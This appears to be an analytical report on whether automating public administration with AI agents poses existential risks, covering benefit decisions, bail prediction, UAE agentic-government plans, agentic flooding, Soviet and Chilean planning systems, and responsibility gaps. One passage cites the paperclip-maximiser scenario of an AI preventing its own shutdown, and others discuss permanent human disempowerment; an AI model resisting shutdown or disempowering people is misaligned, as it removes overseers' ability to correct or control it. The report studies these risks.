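# Existential risks of automating social management with AI, and the conditions for safer use

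## What automated social management is and when its risks count as existential

Social management is the running of a society's common affairs by public bodies and infrastructure operators. The phrase translates a standard Russian term and is broader than the English "public administration", since it covers a company that balances an electricity grid as well as an office that decides welfare claims. Social infrastructure means the systems most people depend on, such as benefits, courts, health care, energy, payments and transport. Public bodies have kept their records on computers for decades. More recently they have begun to let software, much of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), shape or make decisions such as who receives a benefit, whom the tax office audits and who waits for trial at home.

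Most worries about this practice concern error and unfairness, but a larger question is whether it could do harm from which a society, or humanity as a whole, would never recover. In *Philosophical consideration of social risks of intellectual automation of social management*, Mironova (2021), a philosopher at Bashkir State University in Russia, set out to analyse the existential risks of "intellectual" (that is, intelligent) automation, the mechanisms that cause them, and the conditions for safer use. She also proposed general measures and research directions for reducing some of these risks. Her sources include Luciano Floridi on moral responsibility for actions distributed among many agents, a survey of explainable AI, a Reuters story about an Amazon recruiting tool biased against women, and a Wall Street Journal report on an algorithm that helps New York decide whom to release before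 trial.

### One benefit claim, four arrangements

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for help with the rent. Someone or something has to collect evidence of her income and tenancy, assess it, decide on her application, release the money and occasionally revise the rules. Arrangements differ in who or what does each task.

| Task | Clerk with a database | Decision support | Automated decision | AI agent |
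|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Clerk | Clerk and system | System, from fixed sources | Agent, from sources it selects |
| Assessing the claim | Clerk | System scores or recommends | System | Agent |
| Deciding | Clerk | Clerk | System | Agent |
| Paying | Clerk authorises | Clerk authorises | System | Agent |
| Revising working rules | Managers | Managers and developers | Managers and developers | Agent, within limits managers set |

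When the clerk has only a database to consult, she controls nearly everything that matters to the claimant except the law itself. She can disbelieve a record, call the landlord, or notice that an unusual case falls under an exception.

A decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends, while a person, such as a clerk, makes the decision. The clerk has formal authority over the decision, but in practice she controls only whether to depart from the recommendation. Whether she does depends on how much time she has, whether she can see the reasons behind a score, and what happens to clerks who often disagree with the system.

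An automated decision takes effect without a person making it. People exercise control before a claim, when officials write the rules and choose the data, and after it, if the claimant appeals, but no one has to look at the file in between. Such a system may not use AI at all. Luukas Ilves, who co-founded the Agentic State initiative to promote AI agents in government, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Украина среди пяти стран, наиболее активно экспериментирующих с агентным государством* that older government technology was already good at procedures with one right answer, such as deciding whether someone is entitled to a payment. He thinks agents are useful where the work calls for judgment, as with building permits.

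An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who sets the goal and boundaries but no longer directs each step. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly rich countries.) In the rent case, a fully developed agent would choose which bank and employer records to request, decide the claim, and make any payment. It would then compare past payments with later findings of fraud and tighten the threshold for the next claimant. The people in charge would still control the goal, the boundaries, the agent's access to other systems, and the off switch, but they might not know which rule the agent applied on the day the woman's claim failed. That uncertainty comes from the design, and an agency could prevent it by making the agent log every change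 or by forbidding it to change rules. The World Economic Forum (2026) names eligibility assessment and fraud detection among the workflows that governments should consider when they deploy agents.

### Four sizes of harm

If the woman's claim is wrongly rejected and she loses her flat, the harm is to one person, but the same flaw could harm a whole group if it affects everyone whose wages arrive irregularly. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, argue that automation makes harm spread from individuals to groups very easily, because an agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake hurts one. They cite the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals as precedents.

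Systemic harm occurs when a failure spreads through connected systems and disables functions a society needs. For example, a faulty identity service might stop benefits, pharmacies and card payments together. Hundreds of thousands of wrongful refusals are terrible, but they can happen without systemic harm if hospitals, courts and other essential services keep working. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead use "systemic" to describe a type of cause, namely threats that emerge from the way AI combines with social systems and that no single actor intended. Their scale of severity runs from individual and local harm to catastrophic harm, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and then to existential harm, which rules out recovery.

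*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the two definitions of existential risk that dominate the literature. Nick Bostrom (2013) counted a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's chances of a good future. Toby Ord's 2020 definition covers only humanity, and refers to its extinction or a decline in its potential from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh also focuses on humanity, partly because most writing on AI risk does.

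Both definitions set a very high bar. The collapse of one country's automated welfare system would be a disaster but wouldn't meet either, because the rest of the world would carry on and the country might rebuild. Neither definition requires mass death, however. Alongside extinction, Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Automated social management could therefore qualify in principle if it left people permanently unable to correct their institutions, and if that loss were wide enough to determine humanity's prospects. One state's administration is unlikely to do that alone.

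"Existential" also has an older philosophical sense, which concerns what it is to lead a human life as one's own. Someone using this sense may call automation an existential threat because it weakens human judgment and self-direction, even if nobody dies and the process is reversible. Grey and Segerie describe something close to this as ikigai risks, after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. In their scenario, people are safe and comfortable, but machines do everything that used to give their lives meaning. Mironova's abstract doesn't define the term, and either sense would fit its wording. The rest of this report uses Bostrom and Ord's sense, so a loss of human judgment, though serious, counts as existential only if it becomes permanent and drastically reduces what humanity can achieve.

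### A single blow or a slow build-up

Automated administration, such as a rent-support system, would probably contribute to an existential catastrophe only indirectly, if at all. Kasirzadeh's paper offers terms for describing that indirect route.

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar view that existential risk from AI consists in the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a machine far more intelligent than people which, told to make as many paperclips as possible, prevents anyone from switching it off and consumes whatever resources it can reach. Ord makes suddenness part of the concept, since he holds that an existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history".

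Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The outcome is as bad as in the decisive case, but the path to it differs. Kasirzadeh breaks this path into stages borrowed from systems analysis. A disturbance begins somewhere, perhaps as a software fault, and spreads through the connections between systems. It grows as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects feed back to their source. Past some threshold, the whole network changes state abruptly. In one feedback loop Kasirzadeh describes, a state increases surveillance, citizens resist, the state responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each turn. The final trigger may be a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change,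 where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis mainly with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights reinforce one another. This makes the path to collapse understandable but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves the location of the critical threshold to other work. This is a real weakness, because without a known threshold it is hard to tell a society sliding towards collapse from one in temporary difficulty. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, which could weaken the hypothesis, since damage does not accumulate in a society that repairs it faster than it arrives. Whether damage accumulates therefore depends a good deal on how institutions find their mistakes and how interdependent their systems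 are. A related idea, gradual disempowerment, does not involve a collapse and describes people losing influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and the state.

### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious national plan. In April 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI (AI built from agents) within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He spoke of models that act without human intervention, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time, which is close to the fourth column of the table above. Ministers and directors general would be assessed partly on how fast they made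 the change. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the plan reckless and criticized this incentive in particular, writing that speed of adoption is a vendor's measure of success.

The first steps were more cautious than the announcement. In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Two days later the UAE launched the first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (The National, 2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer-service agent, for instance, finds information for the employee who answers the query. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the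 project, insisted that agents do not replace people, at an event where his ministry presented a target of converting 75% of its operations (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*).

By November the official wording had softened. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. It also aims to halve the time government operations take. The Cabinet adopted a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries will build and run their agents, and ordered all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an assistant for the public due in March 2027. Mira will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education,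 according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) reported that seventeen companies and other partners had joined FedAI by 27 November. These announcements give targets and launch dates but no figure for the share of government work that agents already do.

The shift in wording greatly affects what "half of government" means. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it means services with some AI assistance, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back full autonomy in complex areas. The UAE could therefore meet its 50% target either by leaving most consequential decisions with officials or by handing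 a great many of them to AI.

Evidence from elsewhere is similarly mixed. In September 2026, the OECD working group wrote that nearly all OECD governments had adopted AI in some form, and that a shift was under way from tools that support decisions to systems that act. Its members, who wrote in their own names and not for the OECD, judged that capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. A year earlier, the OECD had studied 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. InfoCom's *ΟΟΣΑ* (2025), a Greek summary of the same study, reports that most initiatives had stalled at the pilot stage and that generative AI was still rare.

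Counts of agent projects from 2026 look more dramatic. Simone Maria Parazzoli, co-founder of the Agentic State's observatory, told Exame that it had found 360 projects in 56 countries within 48 days, and that 59% were already in operation (*Governos de 56 países já testam agentes de IA em serviços públicos*, 2026). These figures come from an advocate, and a count of projects doesn't show how many decisions the agents make. Ukraine, one of the countries Parazzoli considers most advanced, has begun to introduce one agent for the public, one for civil servants and one for compliance. Ilves, though enthusiastic, told RBC-Ukraine that he did not think any country had yet made the change across its whole system of government.

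A public AI service can become very large without making any decisions. India's Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about government schemes in 11 languages, had handled more than 9.5 million queries by March 2026, according to Kannan's *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*. In the United States, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of federal agencies were planning pilots with AI agents, while fewer than a third had a documented procedure for shutting one down. If those figures are right, many agencies were preparing to hand over tasks before settling how to shut an agent down, which is one of the few controls people keep when agents do the work.

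People disagree about how far governments should automate public decisions. Some want more automation because existing decisions are slow and inconsistent. Others want to keep human judgment, and a person accountable for the outcome, in decisions that seriously affect people's lives. A third group warns that people could permanently lose control of their institutions. The three groups disagree on three questions of fact: whether anyone finds and corrects wrongful automated decisions, whether failures spread between linked systems, and whether human review keeps people in control.

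## The case for automating public decisions

Supporters of automation compare a machine with the officials who would otherwise decide, because no claimant gets an official who is always alert and impartial. Offices run by people are inconsistent, many are short of staff, and some systems change too fast for anyone to control by hand. Supporters also tend to think that the risks of AI resemble those of earlier technologies, which societies learned to manage.

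### How much depends on the official

In the United States, asylum officers and immigration judges decide whether a person who fears persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) argued that the outcome depends largely on which official gets the case. It compared decisions at four levels, from the first interview up to the federal courts of appeals, including about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Clerks assign cases at random, so judges in the same building who hear many applicants from one country should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims. Yet in Miami one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

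The judge's background mattered too. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a chart of the study's data, shows that female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted asylum more often, and former government employees did so less often.

*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* uses a larger set of records, half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, and proposes another test. If an analyst can predict a judge's ruling before the judge hears the case, the facts presented at the hearing probably have little effect on the ruling. The test is imperfect because the court knows an applicant's nationality from the start, and conditions in that country may justify the result.

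A fixed scoring rule would end this lottery, because it gives two identical files the same score. A language model may not, because its answers can vary between runs. But a rule can also be consistently wrong. If its designers copied the severe Miami judge, every Colombian would face the 5% chance. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas as a way to standardise adjudicators' results. They recommended better training and a more independent appeals process. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky argued that people sometimes have to live with unequal justice because the cures are worse, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

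### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

Wide disagreement between judges means that some of them are getting cases wrong, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether one would, using bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on records from New York City and simulated the results of using its risk rankings to decide who went to jail.

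In one simulation, using a model to decide which defendants to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

These figures depend on how the researchers handled the selective-labels problem. Court records show whether a released defendant got into trouble, but not whether a jailed one would have. If the model rates a jailed defendant as safe, nobody can check the rating, and the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the file leaves out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the evidence for judging a new system comes from decisions made under the old one.

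Kleinberg and colleagues made use of two facts about courts: they assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of 100 should be similar. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can have the model pick ten of them to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

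This comparison can test whether the model would have picked the right additional defendants to jail, but not whether it would have picked the right ones to release, because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To simulate a policy for all defendants, researchers have to estimate that behavior from released defendants with similar records. The study is therefore good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but somewhat weaker evidence for the exact size of the gains. The estimated gains also assume that the model's ranking would decide who went to jail, although judges are free to ignore such advice.

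### Accuracy and the choice of target

Even if every number in the bail study is right, a more basic objection remains. A model can accurately predict something other than what the decision should depend on.

Kleinberg and colleagues recognized this problem and checked whether their gains worsened other outcomes a judge might care about, such as violent crime or racial inequality. Such checks help only with values that someone has recorded. New York law required bail judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the "crime" in the main results was chiefly a missed court date. A judge might also consider a job the defendant would lose in jail, or children with nobody else to look after them. Better prediction of court attendance can't settle how much those things should count, or how large a risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Nor can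 the data settle whether a city should use the model to reduce crime by about a quarter or the number of people in jail by about two-fifths.

In medicine, researchers have measured the gap between a target and the purpose behind it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read short accounts of eight real cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of the condition. Doctors relying on a model that perfectly predicted when patients would meet Sepsis-3 could therefore still act too late.

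*Judging facts, judging norms* describes the related mistake of training a model on facts and then treating its output as a judgment about what someone deserves or whether they broke a rule. One of its examples is bail, where courts use a factual prediction about reoffending to decide whether to release someone. The same could happen to the woman who applied for help with her rent. A fraud model trained on past investigations learns to predict whom investigators catch, and if they mostly looked at people with irregular wages, the model will send them back to the same group.

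Supporters reply that officials also pursue the wrong targets and rarely write them down. The severe Miami judge never had to publish a formula. Someone who builds a model has to name an outcome and a threshold, and outsiders can then dispute both. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits depend on being clear about how a prediction relates to the decision and what the decision is for. The public gets this advantage of automation only if the agency discloses the target and is willing to change it.

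### More applications than staff can read

Even an office that makes good decisions can fail people by making them late. AI has made it much easier to write to the government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for offices that were struggling as a result. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They count an ordinary chatbot with web search as an agent, though it does far less on its own than the agent in the rent example.

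They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government. A language model proposed 2,288 services to investigate and did much of the research, and a person checked the results. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had said that AI was involved. They found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

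In 58 of these, government officials themselves pointed to AI. In 87% of cases, people used AI to produce legally fluent text with little effort, then submitted it by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters in German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

So many independent complaints make it hard to believe that AI has no effect, but they don't show how large the effect is. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Their method probably misses cases that nobody has publicly blamed on AI, and it may include a few where officials blamed AI for a backlog that had other causes.

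Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, mostly on a small scale:

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to process requests | 21 | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims | Legal limits, dependence on suppliers, unclear accountability |
| Make applying harder | 14 | Blocking some internet addresses from a Japanese public consultation | Deters people with genuine claims |
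| Redesign the service | 13 | Checking that case numbers are genuine in South Korean civil courts | Larger reforms can take years |

Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, identity checks and similar obstacles to stop most surges, as they have before. An office can impose these obstacles quickly, which makes them tempting in a crisis, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled applicants more than others. Supporters of automation can fairly argue that an office that can process more cases doesn't need to deter anyone. Schmitz and colleagues agree that agents could greatly increase the number of cases an office handles, but note that comprehensive use of agents has no precedent.

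This doesn't mean that a machine should make the decisions. In nearly all of the 21 cases where governments introduced AI tools, each tool did one step, such as sorting or checking. An agency can also save time by using structured forms, reusing data it already holds, or paying some benefits without waiting for an application. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out which services are most exposed and prepare them before a surge arrives. They think an acute collapse is unlikely, so most agencies have time to do this before they consider handing over decisions.

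### Control faster than people can give it

Some tasks don't allow even a few minutes for a decision. On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, falls. If a large power station fails, it can fall to a dangerous level within seconds, before an operator has worked out what happened, so generators and batteries adjust their output automatically. If that isn't enough, relays cut off some customers to protect the rest. In Britain on 9 August 2019, relays disconnected about a million customers after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators. Waiting for someone to approve the disconnections would have risked a much wider blackout.

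Hardly anyone objects to this kind of automation, and the case for it may get stronger as operators have to coordinate more wind farms, solar panels and batteries. But a relay isn't AI, because it only applies a simple rule that engineers chose in advance. Since officials can spend months discussing which districts should lose power first, the need for speed is a much weaker reason to let a machine choose its own rules than to let it act on existing ones.

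Most administrative decisions are much less urgent. A family about to lose its home may need an answer this week, but not within a second, and an office can make a provisional payment while a person checks the file.

### Two attempts to run an economy by computer

In the twentieth century, some planners hoped to coordinate an entire economy much as engineers coordinate a power grid. The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov began promoting a national computer network in 1962. The network, which became known as OGAS (from the Russian initials for an all-state automated system), was meant to collect figures from workplaces and help planners set production and allocate supplies. Glushkov imagined a main computing centre in Moscow, as many as 200 regional centres, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

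In 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, declined to approve the full network. The finance minister opposed it, partly because a rival agency stood to gain control of it. Factory managers also had reason to dislike a system that might reveal their true output and stocks. Ministries and factories built many computer systems of their own, but most could not exchange data.

Chile's Cybersyn was smaller but got further. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over much of the country's industry, and in 1971 it brought in Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to help coordinate the factories. State-run factories sent daily figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program checked for unusual changes in production. Warnings went first to the people running the factory, and higher officials were told only if the problem continued. Beer wanted to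 catch trouble early without directing every workplace from the capital.

His team built the telex network, a version of the monitoring software and a prototype operations room, but the complete system never came into regular use. The project's most notable success, which needed little computing, came during a strike by truck owners in October 1972, when the government used the telex network to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks it still had. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

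Today's abundant computing power, which advocates of reviving these plans can cite, wouldn't have saved either project, since OGAS stalled over who would control it and Cybersyn ended with the government that had commissioned it. A planning system also faces the same difficulty as the bail model. If a factory manager's bonus depends on tonnes produced, the manager can report accurate figures and still fill a warehouse with goods nobody wants.

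### Ordinary risks and ordinary institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best argument that existing institutions can handle the risks. This supports the case for automation, though Narayanan and Kapoor aren't campaigning for automated government. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

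In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument that a laboratory's discovery harms or helps the public only after a long series of steps. Companies have to turn the capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how quickly AI improves than about how people deploy it. They also think people can keep AI systems under control from outside even without solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what its makers intend.

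Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Prospect, summarising their argument, mentions hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which were delayed for years by unusual situations on the road. Doctors who misuse AI risk malpractice suits and professional discipline, and regulators oversee medical devices. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are now old, but Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades in his interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026).

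Narayanan and Kapoor have changed some of their views. They first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a bias, but in the guide they accept that it is partly justified, because new capabilities now reach users immediately and people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. They also say they should have put more emphasis on resilience, the ability to absorb and adapt to harm, as a response to diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, which they think is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling resilience the most neglected defence. They still saw institutions as a source of stability, but said these institutions needed serious reform. That makes their argument less reassuring for a government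 that plans to automate before it reforms its institutions.

Critics question the argument that AI is a normal technology because its effects will be slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the impact may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, makes the narrower point that the argument doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

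In public administration, the main doubt is whether the things that usually slow AI adoption will do so. Schmitz and colleagues describe AI spreading slowly and piecemeal through public bodies, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But a government can order its ministries to adopt AI by a deadline, as the UAE has done, and few benefit officials face anything like a malpractice suit. Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy as a whole, one ministry could automate most of its decisions within a couple of years, and people who depend on it can't take their claims elsewhere.

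## The case for keeping human judgment and a responsible person

Some philosophers would keep an automated system away from certain decisions even if it made fewer mistakes than a ministry's staff. One of their arguments is that rules and models miss unusual facts that a person might notice. A sufficiently good machine could overcome this problem. Their other two arguments would still apply if the error rate fell, because they concern who is responsible for harm and whether people can understand and influence the decisions that bind them.

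### Rules that hold until something unusual happens

Officials can't verify everything, so they rely on assumptions that they drop when contrary evidence turns up. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980), a paper that Mironova lists among her sources, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave such assumptions an exact form. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

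If the prerequisite follows from what the system has on record, and nothing on record contradicts the justification, the system may draw the conclusion. In the textbook example, a bird can fly unless there is information to the contrary. A benefits office might similarly assume that reported income is actual income unless there is evidence otherwise. For a claimant *x* and an amount *y*, the rule is:

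Reported(*x*, *y*) : Actual(*x*, *y*) / Actual(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the woman who applied for help with her rent used to work in a restaurant. In March, the restaurant's payroll software reported wages of £1,500 to the tax office, but the business collapsed before paying her. The rules for rent support exclude anyone with an income above £1,200. The system has no record that contradicts the payroll report, so it follows the rules correctly but reaches the false conclusion that she received £1,500, and refuses her claim.

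Programmers can repair this by adding a rule that if an employer is insolvent and bank records show no payment, the worker did not receive the reported wage. Once the system has those two facts, the justification fails and the system drops the conclusion. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so logicians call reasoning like Reiter's "non-monotonic".

The repair covers only insolvency. The next problem may be a husband who has his wife's wages sent to his own account, or an employer who entered two workers under one number. The system can't treat a fact as "evidence otherwise" if the fact is missing from its records or if no one has written a rule connecting it with income.

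Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the office also assumes that a claimant's signed statement is true unless there is evidence otherwise, and the woman states that she received nothing in March. If the system applies the income rule first, it concludes that her income is £1,500 and her statement is false. If it applies the statement rule first, it concludes that her income is zero and the employer's report is false. Reiter called each of these coherent sets of conclusions an extension, and his logic gives no reason to prefer one. The office could accept only what both extensions have in common, which leaves her income undecided and sends the file to a person. Or it could set the system to always put the employer's report first, but that setting places the burden of proof on the claimant.

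Language models weaken this argument considerably. If the woman writes that the restaurant closed and she never got her March pay, a model can connect this with her income even though no programmer thought of insolvency. Elena Trufanova of the Russian Academy of Sciences is more sceptical. Her paper *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application* (2025) cites the logician Vladimir Shalack, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT associates words without grasping logical connections between concepts, and that neural networks would therefore block correct reasoning in new and non-standard situations. Models have improved a great deal since then, and we can no longer safely claim that they can't follow a logical argument.

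However well a model reads the file, it will miss facts that aren't in it. A clerk can phone the restaurant's former manager, but an AI agent could do something similar only if the agency let it. A model allowed to make exceptions can also make bad ones. It may accept a well-written lie or treat two similar letters differently. When a fixed rule fails, a lawyer who finds the fault can at least look for everyone it affected.

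An agency can test how well a language model handles exceptions by adding unusual facts to old files and comparing the model's answers with those of experienced clerks. If the model did as well as the clerks, the argument from knowledge would still support giving claimants access to someone who can look beyond the file, but it wouldn't show that a person has to decide every claim.

### Decisions without reasons

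Machine learning produces a table of numerical weights that usually nobody can translate into reasons. In *Deep Risks of Machine Learning*, Dmitry Vinnik (2022), a philosopher at the Financial University in Moscow, compares such networks to the empirical formulas that engineers use successfully without a mathematical proof. He argues that the networks' opacity seriously challenges reasoned argument in public administration, because officials who followed a network's recommendation may later need to correct the decision when they can't or shouldn't use the network. Since they never knew the reasons for the recommendation, they have little basis for deciding what to change.

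One of his examples shows that an opaque system can still be reliable. In 2001 a network built at Perm State University to diagnose aircraft engines repeatedly indicated metal shavings in the oil. Specialists believed that shavings didn't affect any of the measurements the network used, such as temperature, pressure and vibration. But when mechanics took the engines apart, they confirmed every diagnosis. The shavings had slightly changed many measurements at once, which people hadn't noticed.

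The engineers could do without reasons because they could open the engine and check the prediction. When a benefits office refuses to pay a claimant because a model predicts she will commit fraud, nobody will find out what she would have done, as with the jailed defendants in the bail data. The reasons for the prediction are then one of the few things left to check. Vinnik's objection is therefore much stronger against predictions about people when the decision prevents them from proving the prediction wrong than against, say, predictions about which bridges need repair.

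Vinnik is especially wary of automation in the courts. A draft of Russia's national AI strategy suggested that intelligent assistants could make trials more efficient, and he replied that the essential property of a court is justice. He expects automating routine tasks, such as keeping a court record, to encourage automated rulings, first in administrative cases and then in criminal ones. He thinks these rulings would hold people liable for what happened regardless of whether they were at fault. He offers no case in which this has happened, but judging fault can require knowing someone's state of mind, which a record of events may not show.

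Supporters of automation can reply that engineers know how to make models explainable. Vinnik himself describes one method, in which engineers remove the connections a trained network doesn't need to give the right answers, until they can state what is left as an explicit rule. Researchers applied it to networks that had predicted American presidential elections and identified the factors that favored each party's candidate. The method suits small networks, whereas a large language model has billions of weights. An agency can also avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. *Artificial Intelligence as a Factor in State and Society Transformation* (Slavin, 2024) cites a 2020 study which found that US government agencies mostly used simple methods such as classification and regression. If people can't understand such a system, the likely cause is secrecy by the agency or supplier.

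Decisions made by agents built on language models are harder to explain. The agents can write out their reasoning, and Trufanova suggests that people shouldn't trust a decision until someone has checked the logic behind it. But the written reasoning is also generated text and may leave out what produced the decision.

Even a faithful explanation resolves only part of Vinnik's complaint. It might show the woman that her irregular wages raised her fraud score, but somebody at the agency would still have to defend counting irregular wages against her, and change the rule if they couldn't.

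### When nobody seems to be to blame

People usually blame someone for harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both conditions. A manufacturer is responsible for a badly made drill, and an operator for using a good one carelessly. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, it may do something that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or prevent. It then seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible in the traditional sense.

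The gap is narrower than this in public administration. A minister who lets an agent revise its own fraud threshold can foresee that it will wrongly refuse some claims, even without knowing which ones. The minister is responsible for taking that risk and for how well the ministry prepared for the errors.

A culprit is harder to find when harm results from many small, individually reasonable acts. In the restaurant case, the woman loses her flat although none of those who contributed has done anything clearly wrong. The payroll firm reports wages on the day it calculates them, the tax office passes the figures on, a supplier trains a model with them, a manager sets a threshold that fits the budget, and a busy clerk accepts the result.

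Luciano Floridi addressed cases like this in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016). He called the combined result a distributed moral action, meaning a good or bad action produced by interactions that are neither good nor bad in themselves. He proposed holding everyone who helped cause the result fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. This presumption has much the same form as Reiter's default rule. Floridi borrowed partly from strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for damage that was not its fault, and partly from back-propagation, which trains a neural network by sending its error backwards and adjusting each connection that contributed. If everyone in a network of people knows beforehand that they will be held responsible in this way, they all have a reason to find out what their work leads to.

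Floridi's scheme is better at preventing harm than at judging what each person deserves. He separates responsibility from fault, so the clerk can be responsible without having done anything wrong. But calling both the clerk and the minister fully responsible hides their very different powers to change the system. The incentive also depends on people knowing that they belong to the network, and a payroll firm may not know that a benefits office uses its reports. Trufanova quotes Floridi's own warning that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility" when responsibility is spread too thinly.

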